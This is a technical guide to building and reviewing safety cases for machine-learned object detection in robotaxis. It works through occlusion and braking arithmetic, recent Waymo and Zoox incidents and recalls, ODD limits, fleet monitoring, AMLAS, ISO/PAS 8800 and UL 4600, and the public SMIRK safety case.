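| Gap to the lorry | Adult walking at 1.5 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 km/h | No speed is low enough |
| 2 m | 36 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 3 m | 50 km/h (the ODD's limit) | 22 km/h |

The table is slightly optimistic because it assumes a planner holds its speed when it can pass in time. Even so, no vehicle could keep to the right-hand column on an ordinary street full of parked cars. The developer has to decide which movements are reasonable to expect and write those assumptions into the safety case. It is reasonable to expect a running child outside a school, but much less so on a bridge without a pavement. The table also shows that moving over by a metre can help more than a large reduction in speed.

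Where no reasonable speed would prevent a collision, a lower speed still reduces the harm. The developer should state that the safety argument for these cases is based on how severe the injuries would be, and should not claim that the vehicle can always stop.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the girl came from behind a tall SUV, and the vehicle detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

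The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the United States, released preliminary findings on 3 March but had not yet determined the probable cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms the 17 mph speed and the braking, but gives no detection time or impact speed. The only other source for the impact speed is a crash report that Waymo itself submitted, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). It gives 6 mph and places the vehicle within its ODD. The girl reported minor injuries.

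NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked. NTSB's investigators corrected this, reporting that the SUV was in a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and ran between it and the SUV in front. An occlusion rule that slows the automated vehicle only beside parked cars would not have applied, even though children may get out of any queue of vehicles near a school at drop-off time.

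At constant deceleration, braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph, the published speeds, takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, and stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A vehicle at 15 mph that detected the girl at the same distance, and braked equally hard after the same delay, would therefore have stopped before reaching her. This result does not depend on the length of the delay or the braking force, and the margin grows if the impact was slower than 6 mph. She came from the left and contact was near the front right headlight, so she had almost crossed the vehicle's path, and slightly more time might also have let her get clear.

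A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site, where the limit was 25 mph. The calculation shows why compliance with the posted limit is weak evidence of caution, though it doesn't show that the vehicle broke a rule. NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle keeps to speed limits and whether it was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

Waymo's comparison with a human driver needs the same care. If the modelled driver also starts at 17 mph, as Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests, and brakes equally hard (at 6 m/s²), it hits at 14 mph rather than 6 because it starts braking about a third of a second later. The faster response is a benefit, since an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the comparison then measures only reaction time and leaves out whether a careful driver would have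 been going more slowly past that queue, which is what NHTSA is asking.

Local police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from a crossing guard on duty, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. This may matter for liability, but a safety case can't rely on it because children near schools predictably cross this way.

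### Limits on speed, place, time and weather

A developer can also take a hazardous condition out of the ODD. The benefit depends on how concentrated the risk is in that condition. Suppose a fifth of the hypothetical robotaxi's hours are at night and contain 60% of its hazardous misses. Without night driving, the remaining 80% of hours contain 40% of the misses, so the rate per hour falls by half. If the misses were spread evenly over the hours driven, removing night driving would reduce the hours but not the rate.

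Tesla, for example, limits the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that the company moved the closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Asked why the service could not run later, Elon Musk said Tesla was mainly trying not to run over pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. The limit rules out late-night driving but not all driving in the dark, because in winter the sun sets hours before 11 p.m. An ODD limit based on light levels would match the stated weakness better.

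The vehicle also has to detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions. It can easily check street boundaries on a map, but fog may cover only one dip in the road. In Patel and Jung's simulation, heavier rain led to more false detections, and stronger scattering of the laser light led to more missed objects. A developer who excludes dense fog therefore needs a fog detector and evidence that it works, and the robotaxi has to drive slowly enough in light fog to stop safely when dense fog begins. Stopping is also risky if the vehicle ends up in a live lane.

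Temporary limits are useful after an incident if the developer lifts them only for a good reason. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April 2026 after six of its vehicles passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix. It lifted the restriction after improving the vehicles' awareness of freeway closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo imposed a second restriction the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

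The first set of measures dealt with entering a closed freeway, but the second set of events involved a closed lane on an open freeway. In safety-case terms, Waymo had removed one triggering condition while a closely related one remained. Before lifting a limit, a developer should test both the original scenario and variations of it with other signs, cones and layouts. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo's May recall over flooded roads led to extra weather-related constraints in the vehicles' maps. Such constraints work for roads known to flood but not for a street that floods for the first time.

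### What to monitor after release

Each assumption in the safety case should have something that the fleet measures, a threshold and a planned response. For the invented robotaxi, a few might be:

| Assumption | What the fleet measures | When to reopen the argument |
|---|---|---|
| One rare encounter every 10,000 hours | Rare encounters a month, about 42 expected | 60 or more in a month |
| The detector finds objects by 23 m | Distance of the first usable box | Any relevant object first found closer than 23 m |
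| Channels rarely fail together | Objects found by only one channel, or by neither until late | Joint misses above the claimed share |
| 3% of rare encounters are of a new type | First appearances of each type | The share rises, for example after a new city opens |

If the expected rate were right, fewer than one month in a hundred would have 60 or more rare encounters, so the threshold would produce few false alarms. Hazardous misses are too rare for this kind of check, because the requirement permits an average of one every two years. A fleet that meets the requirement exactly has a 9% chance of two or more misses in a given year, so two misses in a year would not prove that a fleet had failed to meet it. Several people might be hurt before the count became convincing. The developer should therefore investigate the cause of every hazardous miss and use statistical checks for milder events.

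Crash counts are an even weaker signal of perception failures. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, and that the Waymo vehicle was standing still in 82 of them. A stationary vehicle that gets hit has usually not missed anything. Many objects that the detector misses entirely also cause no crash, because they are not in the vehicle's path.

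The first known event of a kind is rarely the first to occur. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo vehicle drove around a school bus that was letting children off (*PE25013 Open Resume*, 2025). The agency noted that Waymo's vehicles had covered over 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, and inferred that earlier similar incidents were likely. If people notice one such event in ten, the first they notice will on average be the tenth. After any field event, the developer should therefore search old recordings for the same pattern.

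### How a field event reopens the argument

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had such an event on 20 June 2026 and described it in two versions of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed on 8 and 16 July. An unoccupied robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had marked off with cones. It drove into the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it backwards, and firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes. The filings report no injuries.

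| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Affected software starts operating on public roads |
| 20 June | Robotaxi enters the fire scene |
| 22 June | Zoox starts its investigation and a search for similar events |
| 25 June | Zoox notifies NHTSA |
| 7 July | Zoox's safety committee decides on a recall |
| 8 July | First filing, which mentions an interim measure to keep vehicles away from active fires |
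| 15 July | All 105 affected vehicles have new software |

Reporting the event, looking for others like it, containing the hazard and changing the system are the right steps, but their order is open to question. According to the amended filing with NHTSA, Zoox introduced the interim measure after the recall decision, which came 17 days after the event. Zoox already had some measures for avoiding fires, and the new one strengthened them. In a safety case, the plan for field events should set a deadline for starting containment, because a temporary limit can be imposed before the cause is known.

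Zoox says it had experienced no other event of this kind, but this is limited reassurance because its fleet is small. If all 105 vehicles had driven ten hours a day since 23 April, they would have driven for about 61,000 hours in total. One event in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one per 13,000 hours.

The filing defines the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, and leaves the field for its cause blank. A reviewer of the safety case would need to know the cause, because each possibility affects a different part of the argument. The sensors may have failed to register the smoke, a filter may have removed it as harmless, or the planner may have received the detection and continued driving. If a filter was responsible, the claim that false braking is under control and the claim that the vehicle detects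 obstacles depend on the same setting, and the developer has to reconsider both.

The event also casts doubt on claims about hazards other than smoke. The ODD presumably relied on first responders marking a scene, but the robotaxi arrived before they had placed cones. The developer should therefore look for other hazards that a robotaxi could meet in the minutes before anyone marks them, such as a van that has just overturned. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports that NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how its vehicles respond to emergency scenes.

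### Retesting after retraining

Once the developer has added the missed objects to the training data, the new detector needs more than a test on those objects. Suppose the old and new versions of the robotaxi's detector process the same 1,000 recorded encounters, with these invented results:

| | New version finds the object | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the object | 973 | 7 |
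| Old version misses it | 12 | 8 |

The number of misses falls from 20 to 15, with 12 corrected and seven introduced. Only these 19 encounters, in which the versions disagree, are evidence of which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 36% of the time, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. The seven new misses need attention whatever the total, because the safety case may have listed those configurations as harmless. The developer has to trace each one to a row in the list of triggering conditions and decide whether the release can go ahead.

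The measures around the detector also depend on its version. After retraining, a monitor's threshold for unfamiliar input may no longer suit the detector. Retraining may also change which objects both channels miss, and therefore the value of β. If a developer retests only the detector, the claims about redundancy and monitoring still rest on the old version.

Many developers run a new version in shadow mode, in which it processes live sensor data but does not control the vehicle. Two weeks of shadow driving by the whole hypothetical fleet would provide about 190,000 hours of data, including 19 rare encounters. That is enough driving to reveal a serious problem with detecting ordinary cars, but too few rare encounters to confirm a miss rate of 0.1% for them. With monthly releases, each version would have about 42 rare encounters before being replaced. If it missed none, developers could conclude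 only that its miss rate was probably below 7%. They therefore have to justify each release mainly with targeted tests and evidence that the change was limited.

Waymo's school bus recall shows that a fix can also need checking in the field. The company recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping. It said all of them had received the software fix in November. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a vehicle that passed a bus in Austin on 12 January. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, and that NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has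 received no citations since March 2026.

The vehicles had slowed or stopped first, so they had probably detected the buses, and a better detector might not have helped. The developer should specify in advance what would count as success in the field, for instance no repeat in the next 5,000 encounters with stopped school buses. Such encounters are common enough that a fleet can check this within weeks. Overturned vans are too rare for that, so most of the evidence has to come from track tests.

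### Reporting under the 2026 UN rules

Under the UN rules adopted in June 2026, the manufacturer's duties continue after its safety case is approved. The draft guidance from that spring, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes templates for in-service reports and thresholds that define a "critical occurrence". During approval, the manufacturer has to analyse the root cause of any collision in its road tests. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the causes. After release, collisions fall under in-service monitoring, which takes account of the law of the country where they happened.

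Which failures get reported depends largely on the thresholds. In a paper in the same collection, the associations of vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers note that the regulations base some of them on the triggers of event data recorders, devices that save vehicle data around a crash. They warn that several triggers used in heavy vehicles are unreliable signs of a crash, and that sudden deceleration is too sensitive. For missed objects, the greater problem is triggers that are not sensitive enough. The Santa Monica collision did not set off the airbags, so an airbag trigger alone would not have recorded it. A robotaxi that drives past an undetected van at a steady speed sets off no trigger. Reports based on such triggers will therefore include the failures that ended in an impact or hard braking, but few of the warning signs that came before.

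The experts also debated when a performance problem becomes an unreasonable risk. The engineering society SAE proposed wording under which a limitation counts only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk within the declared ODD. This sensibly prevents reports about every late detection, but it is a problem for rare configurations, because the manufacturer's own logs may undercount them. An authority that receives such an analysis should ask how the manufacturer looked for unnoticed misses.

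The working group's list of future topics includes system updates and their thresholds, and how in-service monitoring will work in practice. Until those are settled, a developer can't rely on the rules to determine when a retrained detector needs a new assessment. The safety case should contain its own criteria for reassessment, such as any new miss on the fixed test set, any change to the sensors or the combining rule, and any extension of the ODD. In the United States, the crash-reporting order already imposes short deadlines. Waymo filed its required report five days after the Santa Monica collision. That is too little time to establish a cause, so the first report will usually describe only what happened, and the safety argument will be updated later.

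## Writing the argument and reviewing it

The developer of the hypothetical robotaxi now has a requirement, a list of triggering conditions, test results, an estimate of what remains untested, and several design measures. The safety case has to connect them so that a reader can find, for any claim, the evidence for it, what that evidence assumes, and the best reason to doubt the claim.

### The argument for the robotaxi

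The tree below splits the top claim by what makes the object hard to detect. An overturned van behind a lorry would fit two branches, so each encounter with a known type goes to the first branch that fits. All the evidence is invented.

- Top claim: on the streets in its ODD, at up to 50 km/h, the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk through objects that are hidden, in unusual poses or unfamiliar in shape.
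  - Criterion: at most 10⁻⁷ hazardous misses an hour, or one in 1,000 rare encounters.
  - Assumption: a rare encounter happens once in 10,000 hours.
  - Objection: a fleet that overlooks overturned vans also leaves them out of its logs, so the true rate may be higher.
  - Claim 1, partly hidden objects: if at least 30% of the facing surface is in direct view from 40 m, perception provides a usable box by 23 m.
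    - Evidence: track approaches past a parked lorry; street recordings with inserted objects at graded levels of occlusion.
    - Assumption: the camera often sees what the lorry hides from the LiDAR.
    - Objection: both sensors sit on the same roof, so the lorry usually blocks both.
  - Claim 2, unusual poses in full view: perception provides a usable box by 23 m.
    - Evidence: 60 track approaches to two overturned vans without a miss; an occupancy check that caught 95% of the objects the detector missed in other tests.
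    - Assumption: the track vans reflect laser light as crashed vans do.
    - Objection: 60 approaches can't show a miss rate below about 5%, and they involved only two vans.
  - Claim 3, unfamiliar shapes in full view: the same requirement.
    - Evidence: inserted 3-D models with varied damage and loads; recordings of people carrying and pushing things.
    - Assumption: a detector that finds the inserted object would find the real one.
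    - Objection: in paired tests, simulation reproduced only four of nine real misses.
  - Claim 4, types that nobody has recorded: they make up about 3% of rare encounters, and perception misses at most 1% of them.
    - Evidence: the number of types seen exactly once; the robotaxi's record on first appearances.
    - Assumption: the detector treats all members of a type alike.
    - Objection: the 3% is an estimate of the missing mass, and its upper confidence limit is several times higher.
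  - Claim 5, fully hidden people: the robotaxi passes places where someone could emerge slowly enough to stop, or to limit the injury.
    - Evidence: speed logs from streets with parked or queuing vehicles; simulated emergences.
    - Assumption: people emerge at walking pace, except near schools, where children run.
    - Objection: the rule depends on recognising such places, and children also run where there is no school.
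  - Claim 6, false braking: the measures above do not cause an unreasonable number of rear-end collisions.
    - Evidence: braking events per 1,000 hours of supervised driving.
    - Assumption: drivers behind a robotaxi keep their usual distance.
    - Objection: the developer measured this before lowering the confidence cut-off to support claim 2.

Claims 1 to 4 share the allowance of one miss per 1,000 rare encounters. One way to divide it is:

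| Branch | Share of rare encounters | Allowed miss rate | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden | 40% | 0.075% | 4,000 |
| Unusual pose | 30% | 0.067% | 4,500 |
| Unfamiliar shape | 27% | 0.074% | 4,000 |
| Type never recorded | 3% | 1% | 300 |

The allowed misses add up to 0.1% of all rare encounters. But testing each branch separately takes about 12,800 encounters, more than four times the 3,000 needed for the undivided claim. Even then, the four results together would guarantee only 80% confidence that every branch meets its limit. Splitting a claim makes the reasoning clearer but weakens the statistical evidence that a given amount of testing can provide. The developer should therefore attach the statistical evidence to the parent claim wherever possible, and use the branches to explain why the result should hold and where the evidence is limited.

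Claim 2 has the weakest support. Sixty approaches support a miss rate of about 5%, but the claim requires a rate about 70 times lower. The occupancy check closes part of this gap, provided that its 95% figure also applies to overturned vans. A reader who saw only a list of passed tests would not notice how much the claim depends on that figure.

The branches also depend on one another in ways a tree does not show. The insertion tool supplies evidence for claims 1 and 3, so a flaw in how it simulates laser echoes would weaken both. Lowering the confidence cut-off strengthens claim 2 but weakens claim 6. A developer can track these dependencies in a table that lists each tool, dataset and software setting with the claims that rely on it.

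### What AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 each add

AMLAS comes from the University of York and covers only the learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and integrating it into the system. Each stage ends with an argument, for which AMLAS provides a GSN pattern to fill in. The process produces 34 artefacts, including documents and three separate datasets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which must not influence the training.

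AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given and helps the developer argue that the detector meets them. For the robotaxi, one such requirement would be "a usable box by 23 m in all but one in 1,000 encounters."

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the specification counts any component that uses at least one AI model as an AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing includes the steps before and after the model. The system under test therefore includes the software that removes duplicate boxes, which can also delete a correct box.

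The specification defines a separate lifecycle for datasets, with requirements, a safety analysis, verification and maintenance. It also calls for two-way links between each safety requirement and the matching data requirements. If the robotaxi must detect overturned vans, a reviewer should be able to trace that requirement to a rule about overturned vans in the training and test data, and back. After release, the developer has to monitor the system and obtain new approval for any modified version before it returns to the road.

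Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) point out in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that ISO/PAS 8800 does not set the safety requirements themselves. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that the standard assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's risk target down into error rates for the AI component. ISCaP is one way to derive those rates.

Abbaspour and colleagues unintentionally show how deriving requirements can go wrong. They list requirements for a module that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. Under one requirement, at least 99% of the module's classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Under another, the module must compute a score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, ten hours contain at least 180,000 of them, and the 99% figure would allow 1,800 errors instead of one.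 The paper presents its list as a proof of concept, but a reviewer of a real case should do this arithmetic on every requirement.

UL 4600 is mainly useful at the end of the process. It covers the whole autonomous product and, in a passage that *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) quotes, "puts forth assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case".

| | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
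|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | The learned component | AI systems in road vehicles | The whole autonomous product |
| Main contribution | Argument patterns and a list of evidence | A lifecycle that includes data and operation | Criteria for judging the finished case |
| Leaves to the developer | The system's safety requirements | The risk target and the AI safety requirements | The choice of tests |

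A developer can use all three together, along with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) leaves ISO 21448 out of its case study, a model that estimates battery charge, because that system has no complex sensors. A LiDAR detector relies on a complex sensor, so its developer can't leave the standard out.

### SMIRK, a complete public case

SMIRK is an emergency braking function that detects pedestrians, built by Borg and colleagues in a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and the complete safety case for its learned component. A radar picks out objects on a collision course, and a camera-based detector decides whether each object is a pedestrian. The detector draws 2-D boxes in the image, so the safety case does not cover 3-D detection. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data by compressing the image and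 trying to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake.

The safety case is large even though the ODD is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The system is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

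On the verification data, about 209,000 images, Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met all its requirements. Three of the results were:

| | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| False boxes per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

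SMIRK needed the check to meet the limit on false boxes, but the check also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses (92%) involved one figure, a male construction worker. The training images contained three adults in casual or business clothes, so the check probably rejected him because he looked different from them.

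All the pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so each probably accounts for about a third of the images within 50 m. On that estimate, the miss rate for the construction worker was between 8% and 9%, above the limit of 7%. SMIRK met the requirement on average but failed it for the worker, although under another requirement a pedestrian's appearance must not matter. The paper examines children as the most difficult group, and its log of known weaknesses lists children and occlusion but not the worker. The design makes this worse because once SMIRK rejects an object in one frame, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

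The third row also contains a discrepancy. Under the written requirement, 99% of five-frame sequences must have no more than one miss, so 1% may fail, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. The measured 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the two limits may be a misprint, but a reviewer would have to ask which.

SMIRK's results for "occluded" pedestrians also need careful interpretation, because nothing in its ODD could hide a person. The label means that the pedestrian's bounding box touches the edge of the image. The detector found 84% of these pedestrians, or 78% with the check. These results are evidence about people entering or leaving the camera's view, but not about people behind parked cars.

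Finally, Borg and colleagues tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen by pairwise selection from 2,430 combinations. All 25 tests count as passed because the criterion was whether SMIRK began to brake, and it did so at the first possible moment each time. Two tests still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s, which implies braking at roughly 4 m/s². With the same braking, the car in the first collision should have slowed to about 11 m/s before impact, and the paper does not explain why it didn't.

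These problems are visible only because the case is public. Commercial developers rarely release this much detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether their cases have similar gaps.

### Apollo, a driverless train, and no 3-D case

Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, assessed the perception system of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, for use on a Dutch motorway. They derived 58 safety requirements and found that the design fulfilled 38. It fulfilled all the requirements for conventional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning. An overall score of two-thirds would therefore be misleading about the part that detects other road users. The assessment covered only the design, so it shows which requirements Apollo has suitable measures for but not whether those measures work on the road.

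The German project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the track. Zeller and Schnitzer describe its method. The team listed 22 known concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. It turned each relevant concern into requirements it could check and looked for evidence that the train's detector met them.

For four concerns the project could not demonstrate this:

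- the gap between synthetic and real data
- unreliability in corner cases
- uncertainty in the model's output, which the project did not address
- drift in the data after release, for which methods exist that the project had not applied

The robotaxi's entire argument is about corner cases, so this gap is the most relevant. Zeller and Schnitzer say closing it requires a way to identify corner cases and a reliable detector of unfamiliar input. The example of SMIRK's construction worker shows how such a detector can cause missed objects.

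The project set aside a fifth concern, that the meaning of the objects might change, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This is reasonable for people on a railway line, but a developer could not dismiss the concern as easily for city streets, where electric scooters appeared within a few years.

The target also differs. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, ten times the invented robotaxi's allowance. A comparison with human drivers can support very different targets. Assuming one human error in 1,000 hours leads to a strict target. But Thomas and Conrad also cite research that could support a looser one, in which train drivers could prevent only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility because trains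 take so long to stop. A developer who appeals to human performance in a safety case should therefore state how it was measured.

A limited literature search found no complete public safety case for a learned 3-D detector. The stopped-car study by Salay and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only one misperception pattern.

### How to review the argument

A reviewer should begin by trying to prove each claim wrong. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that would invalidate a claim. A defeater can contradict the claim directly, as would a recording of an overturned van that the robotaxi failed to detect. It can cast doubt on the evidence, for instance if the vans used in the track tests were cleaner and shinier than crashed ones. Or it can show that the evidence, even if sound, is not enough to support the claim, for instance if only two vans were tested but the claim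 covers every vehicle that could overturn.

Analysing the network can help reviewers decide where to look for weaknesses. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most influenced the detector's output. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) notes that they may show that a detector relies on only some parts of a pedestrian. If it relies on the legs, a reviewer of claim 1 should ask for tests with people whose legs are hidden behind car bonnets.

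The reviewer records every objection and its status: open, answered with evidence, or accepted as a remaining risk. Rewording the claim does not answer an objection unless the robotaxi's permitted operation changes too. If the developer narrows claim 2 to "overturned vans in daylight", either the robotaxi stops driving at night or the case needs another claim for overturned vans at night.

Reviewers can also estimate how many problems they have overlooked. Borg and colleagues had several people inspect SMIRK's requirements separately before they met, and used the overlap between their findings to estimate the remaining work. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems in the robotaxi's case, a second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so the 15 are probably about half of the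 total:

$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together the reviewers have found 25 problems, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to spot, which is likely when the reviewers have the same training. A perception engineer and an accident investigator would make a better pair than two perception engineers.

The next task is to check whether the evidence bears on the claim as written. SMIRK's results provide three examples of a mismatch: an "occluded" group in which nothing hides the pedestrian, a limit that differs between the requirement and the results, and a braking test that a car can pass while hitting someone. For the robotaxi, the reviewer should compare at least these details:

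| Detail | What the claim needs | What a developer may offer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole encounters | Single frames |
| Object | Vans on their side | Vehicles of all kinds |
| Outcome | A usable box by 23 m | A box at any distance |
| Version | The software to be released | Its predecessor |
| Group | Each relevant type | The average over all types |

The last row would have revealed the result for SMIRK's construction worker, so reviewers should ask for the counts in each group and recalculate the rates themselves.

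SMIRK did well on several points of independence and data provenance. A separate company led the verification, and its engineers took no part in developing the model. The pedestrian figures in the verification data did not appear in the training data, and the team kept all frames from one video sequence together when it divided the development data. Otherwise, neighbouring frames could end up on both sides of a split, and the detector would be tested on images almost identical to those it learned from.

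But SMIRK's datasets all came from the same simulator and the same kind of script, so a flaw in how the simulator draws people would affect both training and verification. The simulated world also contained only what the scripts put there. The tests for false braking used cubes, cones and similar shapes, so a reviewer can learn little from them about how the system would respond to dogs or road signs. The project's industrial partners feared liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. That is understandable in a research project, but an assessor of a real vehicle needs this record to judge whether the testers were independent.

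For the robotaxi, the reviewer should trace each test result back to the sensor recording, the labels and the tool version. For rare objects, it is particularly important to check whether the 3-D model of the van in the insertion tests was also used as training data, and whether the detector drafted the labels. If the detector drafted them, the annotators may have overlooked the same objects it did, which would make its measured miss rate too low.

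### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that developers sometimes use GSN to document decisions they have already made. This makes the bias more likely, because a serious objection would then mean redesigning a finished product.

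One response is to write the case earlier. Thomas and Conrad advise developing it alongside the system and using it to guide design decisions. Another is to search for defeaters, which makes someone responsible for finding faults. Both help, but neither removes the developer's interest in the result. SMIRK's team published everything and used separate testers, yet its log of weaknesses still leaves out the group with the highest miss rate near the car. The reviewer should therefore be someone who loses nothing if the release is late.

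A second criticism, made in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), is that ordinary GSN doesn't justify why the evidence is sufficient. The paper describes a proposal by Hawkins and colleagues to separate the safety argument from a confidence argument, which explains why the evidence is good enough. For claim 2, the safety argument would cite the 60 approaches. Trying to explain in the confidence argument why 60 approaches and two vans are enough would show that they aren't.

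Some authors attach a probability to every part of the case. This works for sampling error but not for a question such as whether the developer chose the right definition of a type, because no experiment yields a probability for it. Multiplying expert guesses can also make the result look more exact than it is. If a case depends on 20 independent assumptions and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 82%. If the experts were overconfident and each assumption is only 95% likely, the chance falls to 36%. It is better to give confidence limits where there is a sample, and to list each remaining doubt with a plan for checking it after release. The thresholds in safe.trAIn also rest partly on expert judgement, and Zeller and Schnitzer recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set them together.

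The third criticism is that nobody has fully specified what the detector should detect. Simon Burton and colleagues, in *Mind the Gaps* (2020), use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. Thomas and Conrad observe that training data often define such tasks implicitly, which can make the definition ambiguous, biased or incomplete. In SMIRK, a pedestrian is in effect one of eight figures in the simulator's catalogue. None uses a wheelchair, and testing on the same catalogue cannot reveal the omission.

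Thomas and Conrad describe a partial remedy that divides the ODD into many small parts, such as "daylight, dry street, vehicle on its side within 40 m", each with its own required behaviour, training data and tests. This makes gaps easier to find, but somebody still has to think of each part. For the robotaxi, a specification based on consequences would go further by requiring that the vehicle not hit anything solid enough to injure someone or to be a person. The occupancy check fits this requirement better than a detector with a fixed list of classes. The developer then has to decide how the vehicle should treat plastic bags and steam, but mistakes about these cause false braking and usually show up in testing, whereas an omitted kind of road user may not.

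The last criticism is that developers and regulators may mistake compliance for safety. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off driving feature that lets drivers release the wheel on certain motorways, though they remain responsible for the car. The system wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the feature. Under ISO 26262, the hazard's severity, exposure and controllability ratings put it in the lowest class, "quality management", which requires no special safety measures. An analysis under ISO 21448 gives the same ratings for severity and controllability, but under that standard they require an assessment of the remaining risk. A developer who stopped after the ISO 26262 analysis would have complied with that standard but left the hazard untreated.

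A requirement can also lose its purpose when developers apply it to a neural network. Standards for conventional software require developers to measure how much of the code their tests execute, because untested code may do something unintended. Thomas and Conrad explain that one randomly chosen input can execute most of a network's code, because the same few operations run for every input. The robotaxi's developer could therefore report nearly complete code coverage after testing a single scan of an empty street.

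Standards are still worth following because they reflect lessons from other developers' mistakes and give assessors a common list of questions. But compliance is evidence about the development process, and in the robotaxi's tree it belongs beside the test results, supporting particular claims. An assessor who reads that the developer "performed verification according to ISO/PAS 8800" should still ask how many overturned vans the detector encountered and how many it missed.
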